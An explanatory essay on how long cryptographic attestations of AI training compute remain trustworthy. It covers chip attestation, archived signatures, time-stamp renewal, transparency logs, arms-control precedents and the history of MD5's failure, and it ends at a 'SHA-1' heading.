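# Long-term trustworthiness of cryptographic attestations for AI training compute

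## What a signed record of training compute proves, and how it can fail later

A cryptographic attestation is a digitally signed statement by a device about its own identity, software or activity. Some chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models can already produce attestations, and researchers have proposed building on them to check how much computation ("compute") went into a model. Such a check may have to stay reliable for a long time. A government that accepts signed reports in 2026 could be arguing over them in the 2040s, by which time someone may have broken the mathematics behind the signatures, stolen the keys or lost the files.

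Several government rules depend on how much compute was used to train a model. European Union guidelines presume that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the provider of such a model must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, and providers must keep records of how they estimated the figure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a United States executive order that required a report on any system above 10^26 operations; a later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) compared the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that all three rely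 on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

Self-reporting may be enough for a regulator that can fine a company, but probably not for two rival states. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on security policy, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China under which both must declare any training run above a set amount of compute. Laboratories and data-centre operators would have to generate tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with inventories of chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the party trying to show that it complies the prover and the party that examines the evidence the verifier. A verifier would want at least the identity of every chip, how long each one ran, and fingerprints of the training data and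 of the checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model partway through training.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and commitments

A checkpoint of a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and its owner regards it as a trade secret or a state secret. The verifier therefore receives a hash of the checkpoint, a short fingerprint whose length is the same for data of any size. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces the 800 gigabytes to 32 bytes, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash.

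There are far more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash. Security depends on nobody being able to find them. A collision is any two different files with the same hash. A second preimage is a different file with the same hash as one that is already fixed. For a sound 256-bit hash function, finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts, and finding a second preimage takes about 2^256. The difference matters for old records because someone who wants to swap a file after its hash has been archived needs a second preimage, while someone who prepares both versions beforehand needs only a collision.

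The holder of a private key can compute a digital signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *RAMP* (2026), a paper on distributing encryption keys, gives the standard definition of security. A signature scheme is secure if an attacker who lacks the private key, but can obtain signatures on any messages he chooses, has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on any other message.

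A public key is a number that doesn't show whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by someone else, that the key belongs to a particular person or device. The signer's key needs its own certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that the verifier has to accept as given. This sequence is called a certificate chain.

A commitment is a short value that fixes data now and lets the prover reveal them for checking later. It is binding if the prover cannot later reveal different data that match it, and hiding if nobody can learn anything about the data from it before they are revealed. The simplest way to make one is to hash the data together with a long random string. Without the random string, a verifier who suspects that the prover trained on some public collection of text could hash that collection and compare the two hashes.

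### How one chip attests to itself

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the procedure for NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that many companies use for AI training. NVIDIA publishes little of the design, so the researchers had to intercept messages between the chip and its software. The procedure belongs to a mode that makes the GPU part of a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can attest to the code it runs.

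1. In the factory, NVIDIA burns a secret device identity key into fuses on the chip. Every chip has a different key, nobody can change it afterwards, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it.
2. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet engineers' reference document on the subject, call this kind of statement an endorsement: the manufacturer vouches for the device.
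3. When the chip starts, it measures its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, by hashing it. It mixes the measurements with the fused secret to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, and the device identity key signs a certificate for that.
4. The verifier collects the chain, which has five certificates, and checks every signature up to the root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because compromised software on the prover's machine could supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the five.
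5. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The chip puts the nonce into its report and signs the report with the attestation key, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes for the same generation of chips. Yesterday's report will not pass, since it contains the wrong number.
6. The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of one component. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed list of reference values, meaning the hashes that correct firmware should give, and compares. A single mismatch is enough for the chip to fail.

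The whole check depends on the root of trust, which is the key and code built into the chip. It also uses revocation status and reference values that NVIDIA's servers supply at the time of the check. A verifier who wants to repeat the check in twenty years should save both, along with its own copy of the root certificate, because NVIDIA may no longer be running the same servers.

If every step succeeds, the verifier knows that a chip with a genuine NVIDIA key, running the firmware NVIDIA expects, signed a report after the nonce went out. This is useful but limited. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, so it doesn't show what the machine did afterwards. A record of compute also needs logging software that signs an account of the work and whose own hash appears in an attestation.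 Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) sketch such certificates in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but caution that much of the technology for checking these agreements has yet to be built or seriously tested against attack.

### A run from 2026, disputed in 2046

Suppose that in 2026 a prover trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip delivers an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second, an average that already allows for time spent waiting for data or for other chips. Ninety days have 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

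20,000 × 7,776,000 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

That is about six times the EU's figure and a little under two-thirds of 10^26. Suppose that a treaty in force in 2026 forbade undeclared runs above 10^26, that the prover handed over signed records showing 6.2 × 10^25, and that in 2046 a rival state alleges the true figure was higher. The allegation could be plausible, because any one of three changes would have carried the run past the limit. These are another 12,200 chips running alongside the declared ones, 55 more days, or an effective rate of 6.5 × 10^14.

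| Part of the claim | Signed statements behind it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips | An attestation report and certificate chain for each chip | Whether other chips took part |
| 90 days | Reports that answer nonces throughout the run; signed logs of running time | What a chip did between two challenges |
| 4 × 10^14 operations a second | Counter readings or logs, signed by attested software | Whether the prover tampered with the counters |
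| One training run of one model | Signed hashes of checkpoints, data and code | Whether the files really fit together as a training run |

The number of chips is the best-supported claim, since each chip has its own fused key and certificate. The duration is harder to prove. Challenging every chip once a day produces 1.8 million signed reports and still leaves gaps. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a nonce shows that the device signed the report after the nonce existed, but the values in the report may be much older. Baker and colleagues add that further measures are needed to prove that firmware which passes an occasional check is also present between checks.

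The rate is the weakest of the three factors. H100 chips contain counters for floating-point operations, but according to Ansari they are meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. He says tamper-resistant metering on the chip still requires research and development.

*Training compute thresholds*, a study on the EU's rules, presents a method of estimating total compute from a model's parameters, as well as the hardware-based method. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token (a fragment of text). A model with 400 billion parameters and 26 trillion tokens of training data would thus need about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, which matches the hardware figure. A sceptical reader in 2046 should find the two estimates more convincing together than either alone, because they agree despite using such different methods. But the parameter-based estimate requires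 someone to inspect the model and the data, and a hash of them is not enough.

### Live checks and archived evidence

During the run, the verifier sends a nonce and receives a signed answer within moments. To forge the signature, the prover would have to break the signature scheme before the answer is due, so a live check needs the scheme to be secure only until then. If someone breaks it a year later, the verifier that ran the check can still trust the result, because it knows when it sent the nonce and when the answer came.

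Someone who checks an archived report in 2046, without having witnessed the original exchange, sees a string of bytes with a nonce, a date and a signature. Anyone who can forge that signature in 2046 can also write "2026" in the date field. The nonce does little to help, unless an independent party recorded in 2026 which number the verifier sent. The report's signature scheme, hash function and keys therefore need to remain secure until the last dispute, which is twenty years in the example and possibly longer.

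*Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) considers logs that must stay open to audit for 10 to 30 years and describes a threat it calls "harvest-now, forge-later". An adversary copies signed records today, waits for a machine that can break the signature scheme, and then fabricates or alters entries. The paper concludes that after such a break, a sceptical auditor could no longer tell who produced a signature or when. One remedy is a trusted time stamp, which is evidence from an independent source that the record existed before the break. The time stamp must be renewed under stronger algorithms as the old ones weaken.

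*Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a paper on corporate networks, treats the loss of confidentiality and the forging of signatures as separate attack paths, and the same distinction applies to training records. If an adversary copies an encrypted checkpoint in 2026 and learns to decrypt it in 2040, nothing the prover does in 2035 will keep it secret. A record's authenticity is easier to preserve, because its keepers can add new protection at any time before the old protection fails.

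No cryptographic commitment can be both binding and hiding against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If several data sets fit the same short value, the opponent can find another one and open the commitment falsely. If only one fits, the opponent can try every possibility until they find it and learn the secret data. A prover and a verifier who want a commitment to last until 2046 therefore have to decide which of them will bear the risk that the mathematical assumption behind it fails.

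Signed reports can reveal sensitive information even if their security is never broken. War on the Rocks notes that a sequence of aggregate attestations may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that the party being monitored must allow for what others will later be able to infer from stored data with better tools. A prover therefore has a legitimate reason to want little data archived, which a dishonest prover can also use as an excuse.

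### Four ways for the record to fail

If someone finds a way to forge signatures without the private key, through new mathematics or with a quantum computer, every report that uses that signature scheme becomes doubtful, whichever chip signed it. If a hash function breaks so that collisions become feasible but second preimages do not, the files that an honest prover hashed in 2026 are still safe from later substitution. Only files whose author could have prepared a second version with the same hash in advance become doubtful.

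A thief may steal a key even if the algorithm remains secure. The damage depends on where the key is in the chain. The key fused into a single chip covers one part in 20,000 of the example run, or about 3 × 10^21 operations. With a key that NVIDIA uses to certify devices, the thief could certify any number of chips that don't exist. Birkholz and colleagues write that factories that generate keys outside the chip must guard every copy, with measures ranging from secure enclaves in silicon to locked doors.

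Baker and colleagues say that revocation, a routine function of cryptographic systems, keeps stolen keys from creating permanent vulnerabilities. This seems right for live checks, but it is too optimistic for archives. If NVIDIA revokes a stolen key in 2035, an auditor in 2046 still has to find out whether a signature under that key was made in 2026 or after the theft, and the signature itself carries no reliable date.

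People may also stop trusting the issuer, even if the cryptography is unbroken and no keys have been stolen. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that GPU attestation requires trust in the vendor's hierarchy of keys. Birkholz and colleagues write, "Trust is a choice one makes about another system." A state that accepted an American company's certificates in 2026 may reject them in 2046 even though the signatures still verify, perhaps because it has learned that the company cooperated with an intelligence service, or simply because relations have soured.

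The last kind of failure, which may well be the most common, is loss of the underlying data. Most checks a verifier might want to do in 2046 depend on the training transcript, which consists of the stored data, code, settings and checkpoints needed to repeat parts of the run. Saving one checkpoint an hour for 90 days produces 2,160 files and takes about 1.7 petabytes for the parameters alone, and somebody has to pay to store them for two decades. If a file is lost, its signed hash still identifies the exact contents, but nobody can examine them. It will also be hard to establish whether the loss was accidental.

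### The prover as forger

Textbook definitions of security mostly assume an outside attacker who can obtain signatures on messages of his choosing but lacks the private key and has never touched the device. A prover that wants to cheat is in a much better position because it keeps the chips in its building for years, writes the software, chooses the data before anyone hashes them (so a collision is enough), and usually keeps the archive.

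If the prover extracts a key from one of its own chips, it can sign false reports that *RAMP* doesn't count as forgeries, because its definition covers only attackers without the key. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require, for many uses, that a device's owner be unable to extract its keys. The H100 offers limited assurance of this because its threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, excludes sophisticated physical attacks such as opening the package to probe the connections inside. They describe such attacks as difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but a state with 20,000 chips can keep trying after destroying a few.

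Baker and colleagues consider cases in which the chip designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user all collude against the verifier under government direction. Computer security normally relies on trusting at least one of these parties. If the designer is hostile, even the reference values and the chip's stated speed come from an adversary.

Once the signature scheme breaks, the prover has an incentive that an outside forger lacks, which is to disown its own incriminating records. If the 2026 records were honest, the prover can still claim that the verifier forged them, and nobody can refute this from the signatures alone because the verifier could have done so. An archive that only one party keeps is therefore poor evidence against the other, even when both behaved well.

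### What signatures cannot show at any date

The failures above all concern signed statements, but the allegation in the example may concern chips that signed nothing. All 1.8 million reports from the declared chips could still verify in 2046, with sound algorithms and uncompromised keys, even if another 12,200 chips had run in a building unknown to the verifier. Harack and colleagues list the burden of proving negative claims among the particular challenges of verifying AI agreements.

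Baker and colleagues distinguish between unaccounted use of known data centres and data centres that are hidden. Signed records can help detect the first. If the verifier knows from inspection that a data centre holds 20,000 chips and that they ran almost without pause for 90 days, the certificates for that period must add up to about 43.2 million chip-hours, and a certificate that the prover has held back will leave the total short. This check is only as reliable as the chip count, which comes from on-site inspection or purchase records.

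An NVIDIA attestation also does not show where the machine physically is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* points out, so a report from a hidden site looks the same as one from a declared site. Signatures do not show which pieces of training should be counted together. Ansari mentions developers who split training across reporting boundaries, or who get around a threshold by distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. Each piece could have a valid certificate and stay below the limit.

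To find hidden chips, the verifier has to use other evidence: sales records, electricity use, satellite images, inspections and informants. It also has to look while the chips still exist, because by 2046 the chips of 2026 will most likely be scrap and nobody will be able to count them.

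## Treaty sensors and digital time stamps, 1978 to 2013

Decades before anyone proposed to monitor AI training, arms-control engineers had to deal with provers who might forge their own records. To check a ban on nuclear tests, one state would place seismic sensors on the territory of another and rely on the data they transmitted. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on this problem for many years. He called the two parties the host and the monitor, which correspond to the prover and the verifier.

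The host wants to read everything the sensor transmits, in case the sensor is also spying. The monitor wants to be sure the host has not altered, invented or replayed any data. Third parties such as arbiters must also be able to check the data, since an accusation that only the accuser can verify will not persuade anyone else. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, argued that one system could satisfy all three. He assumed that the sensor worked properly and that cheating could only involve the data. For AI chips, the equivalent would be to assume that nobody had tampered with the counters.

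### Reading without being able to forge

The early designs authenticated a message by encrypting it together with data the monitor expected to find. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons 1985) gives the example of a 48-bit reading followed by 16 zeros. The sensor encrypts all 64 bits, and the monitor accepts the message only if the decrypted version ends in 16 zeros. A host who makes up an encrypted message without the key has a 1 in 65,536 (2^16) chance of getting it accepted.

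An ordinary cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so a host who had the key could read the sensor's data but could also forge them. The monitor can therefore hand over the key only after the message has gone out, and until then the host has to trust that it contains nothing beyond the agreed data. A public-key system solves this problem with two keys. The sensor encrypts with a secret key and the host receives only the decryption key, so the host can read each message before forwarding it but cannot forge one. Modern digital signatures also use separate keys for signing and verifying, but they leave the message itself in plain text.

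This still does not satisfy the arbiter, because a monitor that generated the secret key could use it to fabricate evidence of an explosion, and the host would point this out. Simmons solved this problem in his 1988 paper by chaining two or more authentication channels, so that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. A forgery would be detectable unless all the parties colluded, and no party acting alone could reduce the others' confidence in the data.

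The last property is valuable for training records because a prover who wanted to disown a record could otherwise leak its own key and claim that anyone might have signed. If the record also had a signature under a key that the verifier contributed, the leak would not support that claim. An H100's reports depend on a single certificate chain that begins with the manufacturer, so two rival states would have to add the second key themselves, perhaps in a separate logging device.

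Another device for arms control, called the Red Box, would authenticate and sign sensor data before the host reviews them. According to *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data*, the host could then redact parts of the data, and the monitor could still trust that the rest was authentic. An AI laboratory with trade secrets would probably want to be able to redact data in the same way.

### Hidden messages in valid signatures

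In 1978 the United States was considering a procedure that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* that the Soviet Union would have needed signatures that it could verify and the United States could not forge. He discovered that such signatures could also carry hidden information through what he called a subliminal channel. If the Soviets built the signing module, they could use it to hide the missiles' positions in the Americans' answers, since ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000.

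The story deserves some caution because the blog post *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) relies only on an account Simmons wrote about twenty years after the events. According to the post, the National Security Agency thought his method worked in theory but would have been easy to prevent in practice.

The simplest version of the channel uses two secret encryption keys, but the host believes there is only one. A message encrypted with either key decrypts to the same text, so the host finds nothing wrong. The receiver knows both keys and checks which one the sender used, reading the first as 0 and the second as 1.

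Signatures offer much more room. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, everyone knows a prime number p and a base w. The signer has a secret key u and publishes k = w^u mod p (the remainder after dividing by p). To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, computes x = w^r mod p, and solves

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

for y. The signature is the pair (x, y), and anyone can check it by testing whether w^m and k^x · x^y leave the same remainder. Simmons replaced the random r with a hidden message. A receiver who knows u can recover it as (m − ux) / y, calculated modulo p − 1.

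In a small example, p = 23, w = 5 and u = 6, which gives k = 8. To sign m = 9 while hiding the number 7, the signer computes x = 5^7 mod 23 = 17 and then y = 15. The signature (17, 15) passes the public test. A receiver who knows that u = 6 computes (9 − 6 × 17) / 15 modulo 22 and gets 7. With numbers of realistic size, someone without u cannot tell the hidden message from a random choice. However, the receiver must hold the signer's secret key and can therefore also forge signatures.

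Simmons also showed how to use a newer scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir, which he considered the most practical for the purpose. John Pollard broke that scheme in the week after the conference where Simmons presented it.

By 1998 the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. At 200 bits each, the 1.8 million reports of the example run could carry 45 megabytes, which is far too little for an 800-gigabyte checkpoint but plenty for the training settings and much of the source code. A prover that has to install signing hardware from a rival state should therefore insist on a scheme with only one valid signature per message, or on a procedure that lets the prover help choose the random number.

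Schneier and Kelsey (1996), in *Automatic Event-Stream Notarization Using Digital Signatures*, proposed a legitimate use for the same spare bits. Signing devices would put auditing information into the padding that some schemes add to a message, making it easier to limit the damage from a stolen device or a broken hash function.

### How the test-ban network signs its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. It has not entered into force, but its preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of seismic, underwater-sound, infrasound and radionuclide stations. A Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication for monitoring by many states, with signatures at all critical stations. With a shared secret key, any state able to check the data could also have forged them.

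At a typical seismic station, a digitiser turns ground motion into numbers and groups them into frames. Güralp's *CD1.1 User Manual* describes equipment in which a hardware module hashes each frame or part of a frame, signs the hash and appends the signature. The private key stays inside the module, and each station needs a certificate for the matching public key. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a course held in April 2026, still taught operators to generate key pairs and install certificates.

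The CTBTO's station network has outlasted its original cryptography, since the hash function, key length and signing hardware all needed replacing in under twenty years. Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues write in *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, a poster on the software that more than 100 stations use, that the CTBTO adopted the US Digital Signature Standard in 1999. It used the hash function SHA-1 and keys of up to 1,024 bits, neither of which offers enough security any longer. Engineers tested a replacement, the elliptic-curve algorithm ECDSA, at stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine in 2018. The maker of the preferred signing module had announced in 2017 that it would stop production, so the CTBTO added support for a smart card that cost 56 euros, compared with more than 1,000 for the module.

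Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes a similar project that began in 1999 for an unnamed international monitoring body. Its member states did not trust each other, so no single person was to control any part of the system that others had to trust. The designers considered threshold cryptography, which splits a key so that several people must cooperate to use it, but found no practical version for the signature standard that the members preferred. Instead, they adopted a procedure in which several operators had to request the same certificate before the central server would issue it. The format reserved 40 bytes for the signature in each frame. A common ECDSA signature takes 64 bytes, so such a format can hinder a later change of algorithm.

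New keys protect only new data. A seismic record from 2001 still has its old signature, and a state that wanted to dispute the record could claim that someone had since forged it. The best answer is proof that the record existed before anyone could have forged it.

### Why the date matters

Suppose an auditor in 2046 examines a chip's report dated 2026, and someone learned to forge such signatures in 2038. The signature is certain to verify whether the chip or a competent forger made it, so a successful verification gives the auditor no evidence about which one did.

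Now suppose an independent party's time stamp proves that the same report, with its signature, existed in 2030. A forger in 2038 could not have arranged this, so the auditor can judge the signature by what attackers could do in 2030.

A time stamp gives the latest time at which the chip could have signed the report. The verifier's nonce gives the earliest, provided that someone independent recorded when the verifier chose it. These two times may be only minutes apart. They cannot show that the report is true, since a prover who had extracted the chip's key by 2026 could have signed a false report and obtained a valid time stamp for it.

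A signature scheme may be broken well before the public learns of it. If an intelligence service broke a scheme in 2033 and kept this secret until 2038, records first time-stamped in 2035 would seem to predate the break, even though they could have been forged. Stamping records on the day they are signed is safer than waiting for news of a break.

### Linked time stamps

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta (1991) asked how to date a file when its owner can easily change the date on the disk. In the obvious solution, a service receives a copy of the file and notes the time. In their improved version, the client sends only a hash, which keeps the file private, and the service returns a signed certificate with the hash and the time. A client could still bribe the service to sign an earlier date.

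Their remedy was to link the certificates. The certificate for request n contains the client's hash, the time, details of request n − 1, and a hash of that request's link to its predecessor. To insert a false certificate between two old ones, the service would have to change data that other clients already hold. An auditor who doubts a certificate can ask the clients before and after it for theirs and check that the links match. A dishonest service could still invent a chain of fictitious clients so long that the auditor might give up before reaching a real one.

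Haber and Stornetta also proposed a method without a central service. The document's hash seeds a random-number generator, which picks, say, ten people from a large list to sign and date the hash, so the owner cannot choose the signers directly. If a tenth of the people on the list are corrupt, the chance that all ten signers are corrupt is one in ten billion. The owner could keep making small changes to the document until the generator picked ten corrupt signers, but this would take about ten billion attempts on average.

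Dave Bayer joined Haber and Stornetta for *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1993), which replaced the chain with a tree of hashes. The service combines a batch of requests into one final value and publishes it widely. Surety, which Haber and Stornetta founded, began printing these values in the classified section of the New York Times in 1995. To backdate a file, someone would have had to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries across the country.

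The 1993 paper also introduced time-stamp renewal. If a time stamp depends on an algorithm that may soon fail, its holder submits the document and the old time stamp to a service that uses a stronger algorithm. The new stamp proves that the old stamp existed while it was still hard to forge, so the original date remains trustworthy after the old algorithm fails. The holder can repeat this as often as necessary.

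### The Evidence Record Syntax

RFC 3161 (2001) turned these ideas into an Internet standard for requesting signed time stamps. The client sends a hash and usually a nonce, and the time-stamping authority returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. The RFC warns that if someone steals the authority's key, no token signed with it can be trusted without other evidence, such as an audit trail or a second token from a different authority.

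RFC 4998 (2007), the Evidence Record Syntax, defines how an archive should maintain time-stamp tokens over decades.

1. The archive hashes every file. For the example run these include 1.8 million chip reports and 2,160 checkpoints.
2. It arranges the hashes in small groups, most simply pairs, sorts each group, joins the members and hashes the result. It repeats this with the new hashes until one remains, the root.
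3. It sends the root to a time-stamping authority. One signed token now covers every file.
4. For each file it keeps the few neighbouring hashes that someone would need to recompute the root from that file. With 1.8 million files in pairs, this is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

The reports contain the chips' signatures, so the token dates the signatures too. Even if someone can forge a chip's signature in 2036, they will not be able to add a false report to the 2026 tree.

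If quantum computers begin to threaten the signature on the 2026 token in 2033 but SHA-256 remains sound, the archive hashes the old token with SHA-256 and has an authority with a stronger signature scheme stamp the result. The two stamps form a chain. Adding the second stamp takes a few seconds and a few kilobytes, and the archive doesn't need to open the original files.

Suppose next that in 2039 mathematicians report progress against SHA-256. The archive chooses a new hash function H and reads every original file again. For each file d, with T standing for all its time stamps so far, it computes

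H( H(d) followed by H(T) ).

It builds a new tree from these values, obtains a new token for the root and starts a new chain.

| Year | What has weakened | What the archive covers with the new stamp | Does it need the original files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Nothing yet | All reports, logs and checkpoints | Yes |
| 2033 | The signature on the 2026 stamp | The 2026 stamp | No |
| 2039 | SHA-256 | All the files again, with the stamps of 2026 and 2033 | Yes |

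In 2039, the new hash function must be applied to the files themselves, while the old hashes still identify them. Stamping only the old hashes would take much less work, but if second preimages for SHA-256 later became feasible, someone could construct a different checkpoint with the same old hash, and the new stamp would fit both files equally well.

A collision attack on SHA-256 discovered in 2039 would not by itself let anyone replace the files that the archive hashed in 2026. The archive should still act at that point, because any new stamp that used SHA-256 would be unreliable, and it would be too late to act once second-preimage attacks were possible.

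This step is slow for training records because the checkpoints come to about 1.7 petabytes. Reading them takes two days at 10 gigabytes a second, and far longer if they are on tapes in several places. If the prover has lost a checkpoint by then, the archive can still renew the report that mentions it, but the link from the report to the missing file remains a SHA-256 hash. If the checkpoints are secret, only the prover can rehash them, and the verifier needs some way to supervise the work.

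An auditor in 2046 begins with the newest stamp, from 2039, which must meet 2046 standards. It shows that the files and the earlier stamps existed in 2039, when SHA-256 was still sound. The 2033 stamp was therefore genuine, and it shows that the 2026 stamp existed before anyone could forge its signature. The 2026 stamp then shows that the chips' reports existed in 2026. The auditor also needs the certificates and revocation lists from each date, so the archive has to collect them at the time.

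A single late renewal makes a chain of time stamps untrustworthy. If forgery became possible in 2032 and the archive renewed in 2033, someone could have forged a token dated 2026 before the renewal and had it renewed with a genuine stamp. Later stamps cannot fix this, so a careful archive renews years early or has two authorities with different algorithms stamp everything from the beginning.

### Append-only logs and witnesses

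A time-stamping authority helps only if both sides trust it. The United States and China might not agree on one, and a state could order an authority on its territory to sign a false date. An append-only log requires less trust because anyone can check whether its operator has removed or altered an entry.

The best-known design is Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google published as RFC 6962 in 2013. It records the certificates that identify websites. The operator arranges all entries in a hash tree and regularly signs the tree's root together with the number of entries and the time.

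The operator uses an inclusion proof to show that an entry is in the log. In a log of eight entries, the proof for the third consists of the hash of the fourth, the joint hash of the first two and the joint hash of the last four. The checker combines these with the third entry and compares the result with the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes per proof, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A consistency proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

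These proofs do not stop an operator from keeping two logs. The operator could show the verifier a tree that includes a chip's report for 3 May and show an arbiter another tree without it. Both trees could grow properly for years, and every proof would pass each party's checks. The parties can detect the fraud only by comparing the roots they have received.

Independent witnesses can do this routinely. Each witness remembers the last root it saw, requires a consistency proof for the next one, and signs only if the proof is correct. Users reject any root without enough witness signatures. If a root needs signatures from k of n witnesses, two conflicting roots that both have enough signatures must share at least 2k − n signers. If four of five witnesses must sign, at least three would have to sign both roots, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

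Two rival states could also require signatures from both of them on every root. As in Simmons's chained channels, each state would then have to trust only its own witness. But each would also have a veto, so a prover in trouble could stop the log by refusing to sign. A rule that counts a refusal as a breach would help, although the refusing state would very likely blame a technical fault. The witnesses' signatures need renewing like any others. It may still be worth printing the root in a small newspaper advertisement, which needs no renewal.

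### What European archives have to do

Long-term preservation of electronic signatures is a routine service under European rules. By 2013 the standards body ETSI had defined four signature levels. The first level contains the signature and identifies the signer's certificate. The second adds a trusted time stamp. The third adds the other certificates and the revocation information needed to check the signature. The fourth adds archive time stamps, which whoever keeps the document renews for as long as it matters.

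Article 34 of eIDAS (2014), the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, requires a qualified preservation service to use methods that can keep a signature trustworthy after its technology becomes obsolete, but sets no timetable. In practice, a service has to watch for weakened algorithms and expiring certificates and add a new time stamp before either makes the signature unreliable. Germany's federal office for information security based its archiving guideline on evidence records and hash trees. *Health informatics*, an international standard, specifies long-term signature formats for preserving medical documents.

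An EU court presumes that the date on a qualified time stamp is accurate and that the stamped data are intact, so whoever disputes them has to produce evidence. No such presumption binds a government outside the EU. The parties to a treaty on AI training would have to write an equivalent rule into it and agree in advance whose time stamps to accept.

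## How MD5 and SHA-1 failed, 1996 to 2020

People who run an archive that renews its time stamps have to know when a hash function is weakening and how long they have to act. The best evidence comes from MD5, which Ron Rivest designed in 1991, and SHA-1, a US standard from 1995. Both were used almost everywhere. Cryptographers published warnings about each function years before anyone could forge anything, and people kept using both long afterwards.

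### MD5

MD5 cuts a file into 512-bit blocks and processes them in order. A compression function mixes each block into a 128-bit internal state, which begins at a fixed value. The state after the last block is the hash. If two files of equal length reach the same state at the same point, anyone can append identical data to both and their hashes will still match.

Dobbertin (1996), in *The Status of MD5 After a Recent Attack*, reported two different blocks that lead from the same starting state to the same result. Finding them took about ten hours on a Pentium PC. This was not yet a collision for MD5, because the attack produced its own starting state rather than using the one MD5 specifies, but he expected that further work could lead to one. He advised against using MD5 in future signature schemes and recommended SHA-1 or RIPEMD-160. He thought MD5 was still suitable for uses that don't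 require collisions to be hard to find.

A team led by Xiaoyun Wang published full collisions for MD5 in 2004. Many practitioners were not worried, since the colliding files had to be identical apart from a few random-looking bytes. In 2007 Marc Stevens and others removed this restriction with a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker takes any two files, however different, and appends a short computed block to each so that the hashes match.

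*MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) used the method to forge a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites.

1. They prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One was for an ordinary website and the other gave its holder the power to issue certificates.
2. The hash covered a serial number and a validity period that the real authority would fill in, so they had to guess both several days ahead.
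3. They bought the ordinary certificate at the moment when they expected those values to come up. Three weekends of attempts failed and the fourth succeeded.
4. They copied the authority's signature onto the other certificate. It was valid there too, because a signature covers only the hash.

Each attempt took about 18 hours on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles and another 3 to 10 hours on a PC, for a total of roughly 2^51 calls to the compression function. The certificates cost $657 in total. All common browsers would have trusted any website certificate the team issued, but the team backdated its forged certificate authority so that browsers would treat it as expired. A chip manufacturer that signed device certificates with a weak hash would run the same risk if a customer could influence the certificates' contents.

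Microsoft barred MD5 from its certificate programme in 2009, and an industry body for certificate authorities followed in 2011. In May 2012 researchers discovered Flame, espionage malware that spread through Windows Update with a forged Microsoft signature. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, reconstructed the attack from the one certificate that survived. The reconstruction that best fit the evidence took 2^49.3 calls to the compression function, or about 40,000 hours on a single processor core. They also proved that this type of attack needs at least 2^46.6 calls.

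Microsoft had been moving its new signatures away from MD5 since at least 2008. But its software still accepted old MD5 signatures, and the company had overlooked a licensing service that kept making new ones. An archive of training records has the same weakness because its purpose is to accept old signatures, so banning new signatures that use a weak hash function does not protect it.

### SHA-1

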